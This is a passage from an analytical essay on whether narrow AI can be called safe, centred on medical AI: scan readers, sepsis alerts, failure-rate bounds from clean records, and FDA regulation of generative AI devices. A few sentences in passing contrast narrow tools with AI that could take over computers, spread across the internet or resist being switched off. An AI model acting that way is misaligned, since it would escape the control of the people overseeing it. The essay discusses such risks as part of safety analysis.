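The program does very well outside its domain, which matters most for the catastrophes that concern Mateusz. Inside the domain, the proposal relies on people noticing harmful effects before they become unacceptable. People could plausibly notice in time if a system were gradually taking over more computers, but a missed bleed may give no sign until the patient collapses.

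Mateusz also requires developers to know enough about a domain to be sure that the system's effects are limited or that people can interrupt them, a condition many medical products would struggle to meet. This rules out poorly understood domains where the possible harm is large. Mateusz counts medical research and psychotherapy among the "high-risk" domains, where the abilities needed to do great good are hard to separate from those that could do great damage.

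One of the essay's examples is an AI surgeon that guides a robot. Its mistakes could kill or permanently injure a patient, so it would first try its actions on a digital model of the patient's body. It would hand over to a human surgeon when the uncertainty and the stakes were both high. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the digital model matching the patient and the system recognising when it is uncertain. Both are hardest with unusual patients, so dataset shift could weaken the safeguards as well as the system itself.

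Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Mateusz looks at the whole arrangement, not just the model. If a hospital let the head-scan program send unflagged patients home automatically, the program would become far more dangerous even though its weights stayed the same.

### The flight scheduler and the scan reader

Checking every itinerary that Yampolskiy's flight scheduler produces is even better than testing the scheduler. Software can compare each departure date with the date the traveller has to arrive and reject any itinerary that leaves too late, so the rule would hold even if the scheduler were unreliable.

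A program that reads scans has no equivalent check. Somebody has to read the scan to find out whether the program missed a bleed, which is the work the program was supposed to make quicker. Radiologists can catch missed bleeds only as long as they keep reading every scan carefully.

Even the flight scheduler is safe only against errors that somebody has thought of. It could follow the rule about dates and still allow only 20 minutes to change planes at a huge airport. It could also work perfectly until an airline changed its timetable, and then keep using the old one. The conditions in which a program works can change even when its task stays the same. For example, a program that finds bleeds will receive different images when a hospital buys a new scanner.

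Yampolskiy's other example on The Great Simplification was a protein-folding model: "It folds proteins. That's all it does." This is a better comparison for a scan reader, because nobody can write down a simple rule for a correct answer in either task. But a biologist can usually test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory before anyone's health depends on it, and a wrong prediction mostly wastes time. An error in reading a head scan may go unnoticed until it harms the patient.

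### How much use does a safety claim need?

If nobody can check every answer, a claim that a system is safe has to rest largely on experience with it. A simple calculation shows how much experience is needed.

Suppose hospitals use the head-scan program *n* times without a serious failure, meaning that no patient dies or suffers lasting damage because of it. If the true chance of a serious failure is *p* each time, and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

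(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. For a hospital that scans 50 heads a day, this means:

| Upper bound on serious failures | Uses needed with no serious failure | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
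| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 164 years |

A single serious failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 47,000 uses to support a claim that at most one use in 10,000 ends in serious failure. Even that rate would allow up to 1,000 serious failures in ten million scans.

The bound also depends on what counts as a use. If 5% of scans show a bleed, 30,000 scans include only 1,500 patients whose bleed the program could miss. For those patients, the same clean record supports a bound of only one in 500.

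The calculation assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, 30,000 uses with no known failure support a bound of one failure in 1,000 uses, not one in 10,000. If nobody knows what share of failures people notice, the record supports no bound. For most medical AI devices, the public doesn't know the number of uses either.

Google's eye-screening program in India had screened more than 600,000 people, but experts checked only a sample, which included 146 patients with severe disease. The program missed none of them, which supports an upper bound of only about one in 50 on its miss rate for severe disease.

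The calculation is weaker for new hospitals because uses at one hospital are not independent evidence about another. A maker can learn a lot about one scanner from thirty thousand of its scans, but little about a different scanner model. Counting hospitals instead of uses may make more sense. If a maker picked ten hospitals at random and found no serious problem at any of them, up to 26% of all hospitals could still have one. The maker would need to check 59 hospitals to bring that figure below 5%.

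A new version raises the same difficulty. If the maker retrains the program every year, a hospital that scans 50 heads a day will collect about 18,000 uses of each version, too few to support a bound of one in 10,000. The maker can carry over some of the old evidence if it has good reason to think the versions behave alike, but it needs to test that. A hundred such hospitals together could collect 30,000 uses in six days, but learning what happened to the patients would take much longer.

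A bounded purpose makes it easier to estimate safety from past cases. Head scans are similar enough that a system's results on a large number of them are good evidence of how it will do on the next. A chatbot's record is weaker evidence, because even after answering 30,000 questions safely, it may next get a kind of question it has never faced.

### Are the methods known and only neglected?

Defenders of narrow AI could reply that these calculations are routine, and that medical AI has a mixed record only because makers and hospitals don't use the methods engineers already have. Much of the evidence supports them, since these methods required no scientific discovery. A silent test can show whether a sepsis model warns doctors in time. New cut-offs largely solved the Scottish mammography problem, and training the algorithm that predicted cost on a different target removed most of its racial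 bias.

But some of the problems are still open research questions. Corrections that make a model fair at one hospital may not make it fair at the next. Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians spot bad advice. And when a model's warnings prevent emergencies, it is hard to tell from the records whether the model still works.

Known monitoring methods are also neglected partly because each group expects another to take responsibility for them, which better engineering won't change. When the FDA sought views on monitoring AI devices after sale, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new universal requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to keep their products working well but that "that's not always happening".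 She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools they buy.

The reply therefore fairly strongly supports the claim that engineers can make many narrow systems safe with known methods, but it does not support the claim that the systems in use are already safe. Patients are just as exposed when a known method is not used as when no method exists.

### Does safety slow adoption?

Neglect would matter less if institutions refused to adopt AI until it was safe, because badly tested systems would never reach patients. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that something like this already happens. They say that safety concerns greatly slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences, often through regulators such as the FDA, and they expect this to continue.

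Their evidence includes a survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most of these used simple, decades-old statistics. They also cite self-driving cars. A game-playing program can improve in a few hours by playing itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could let them practise on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

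Some medical evidence, such as Sweden's large trial of AI-supported breast screening, gives some support to the view that a bounded purpose makes safety easier to establish. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own medical example, Epic's first sepsis model, counts against them. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without good evidence that its warnings came in time.

This model was a fairly simple formula, yet they blame its failure on the difficulty of checking complex models with many inputs. Simple methods can spread quickly and still fail, so their popularity is weak evidence that institutions are being careful.

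The speed limit seems to work best where somebody demands evidence before a product goes into use, and less well for a tool that arrives as part of software the hospital already has. It can also delay good products as well as bad ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are credible worries about regulation becoming too burdensome. If safety concerns are still holding back narrow AI, the people responsible for adopting it evidently don't regard its safety as solved.

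### Is medicine a fair test?

AI may be unusually hard to make safe in medicine. Bodies vary, diagnoses change, and a doctor may not learn for years whether a program was right. One could reasonably argue that we can learn little from sepsis alarms about narrow AI that sorts parcels or filters spam.

This objection holds for tasks with quick, clear answers. A warehouse, for example, soon learns that a parcel has gone to the wrong town. But many of the most serious uses of narrow AI, where a wrong prediction can ruin somebody's life, are about as hard to check as medicine, and some are harder. A hospital can compare a scan with a biopsy or a later diagnosis, while an employer that uses software to reject applicants never finds out how well they would have done the job.

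People also argue nearly the opposite, that medicine is unusually well regulated and less regulated fields probably do worse. This is probably right where high-stakes decisions get little oversight, but it is an inference. Some fields, such as aviation, regulate software at least as strictly as medicine does, and in others poor performance does less damage. Medical regulation is also uneven. The best-known failures in routine use, Epic's sepsis model and the algorithm that predicted cost, were not authorised devices. This fits the idea that regulation helps, but two examples can't establish it, and researchers may have studied these two because hospitals used them so widely.

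### Are the harms limited and reversible?

The most lenient argument for calling narrow AI safe accepts that it will fail. An AI that reads scans badly can't spread across the internet or resist being switched off, and society can learn from its mistakes and replace it. On this view, narrow AI safety should count as "solved" in the same sense as the safety of cars or medicines, which hurt people every day, though few people would call their safety an unsolved technical problem.

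The four conditions for calling narrow AI safe allow for failures, but only if people know roughly how often the failures happen and correct them. Regulators have trials that estimate the common side effects of most drugs, but the public has no comparable evidence for most AI devices.

The harm is also irreversible for the patient, even if society can recover from it, because no hospital can restore brain tissue that died while a scan waited in the queue. Small harms can also add up. The algorithm that predicted cost made the same mistake across many health systems, and a fault that caused one extra missed bleed a month at each of 500 hospitals would cause 6,000 a year.

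A program can also be hard to switch off once hospitals depend on it, as they did on Epic's old sepsis model. The argument works well for a product whose errors people count and correct, but if nobody monitors the product, there is no evidence for the assumption that its harm is limited.

### Generative AI devices

Narrow medical AI may not stay narrow, because a company can build a product with one medical purpose on a generative model that can produce text on almost any subject. An FDA official confirmed to MedTech Dive that, as of September 2026, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. But it had given "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review, to tools from Aidoc and another company. These tools interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

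Other generative products reach patients without authorisation. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets some companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness advice, and said the feature did not need FDA review.

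On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, according to the FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's main difficulty is testing. It has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the paper says that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

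The intended use is also harder to enforce. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's account of the paper, describes a conversation that starts with general information and gradually becomes more directive. A heart-rhythm monitor could report only a rhythm, but a chatbot intended to explain test results might tell a frightened user whether to call an ambulance, and either answer could be wrong.

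The FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. The maker would use standard tests to assess the finished product's medical knowledge, reasoning and safety, then confirm the results with real patients' data, a silent trial in a clinic or, in some cases, a prospective study. The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

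The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the idea of general "competency". The Chamber, a business federation, wants the FDA to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when somebody needs urgent care. This is in effect an argument for keeping a bounded purpose, which would make test results much easier to interpret. But testing specific tasks doesn't remove a model's other abilities. Mateusz's AI surgeon would ideally have no knowledge irrelevant to its work, whereas a product built on a general model starts with all that model's knowledge.

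Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more basic problem. The FDA has not explained how makers should set pass marks for a device whose answers vary, and it is still asking how large the tests should be. Without a definition of failure, nobody can count failures, which the 3/*n* calculation requires.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this, because very rare failures will show up only after wide use, whatever the maker does beforehand. But the trade depends on the monitoring, which is weak even for devices with fixed tasks. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

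Updates add to the uncertainty. A device maker may rely on a general model that another company can change. The maker would then have a new version to test, perhaps without knowing what had changed. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has suggested that developers of general models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them, and has asked how device makers should detect such changes.

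The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Developers know their own models best, but only a hospital can see how its staff and patients use them.

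The FDA has also not settled which generative tools count as devices. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most of those on sale avoid the agency's rules by sticking to work such as administration. General chatbots are outside its oversight even when people use them for mental health support. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later.
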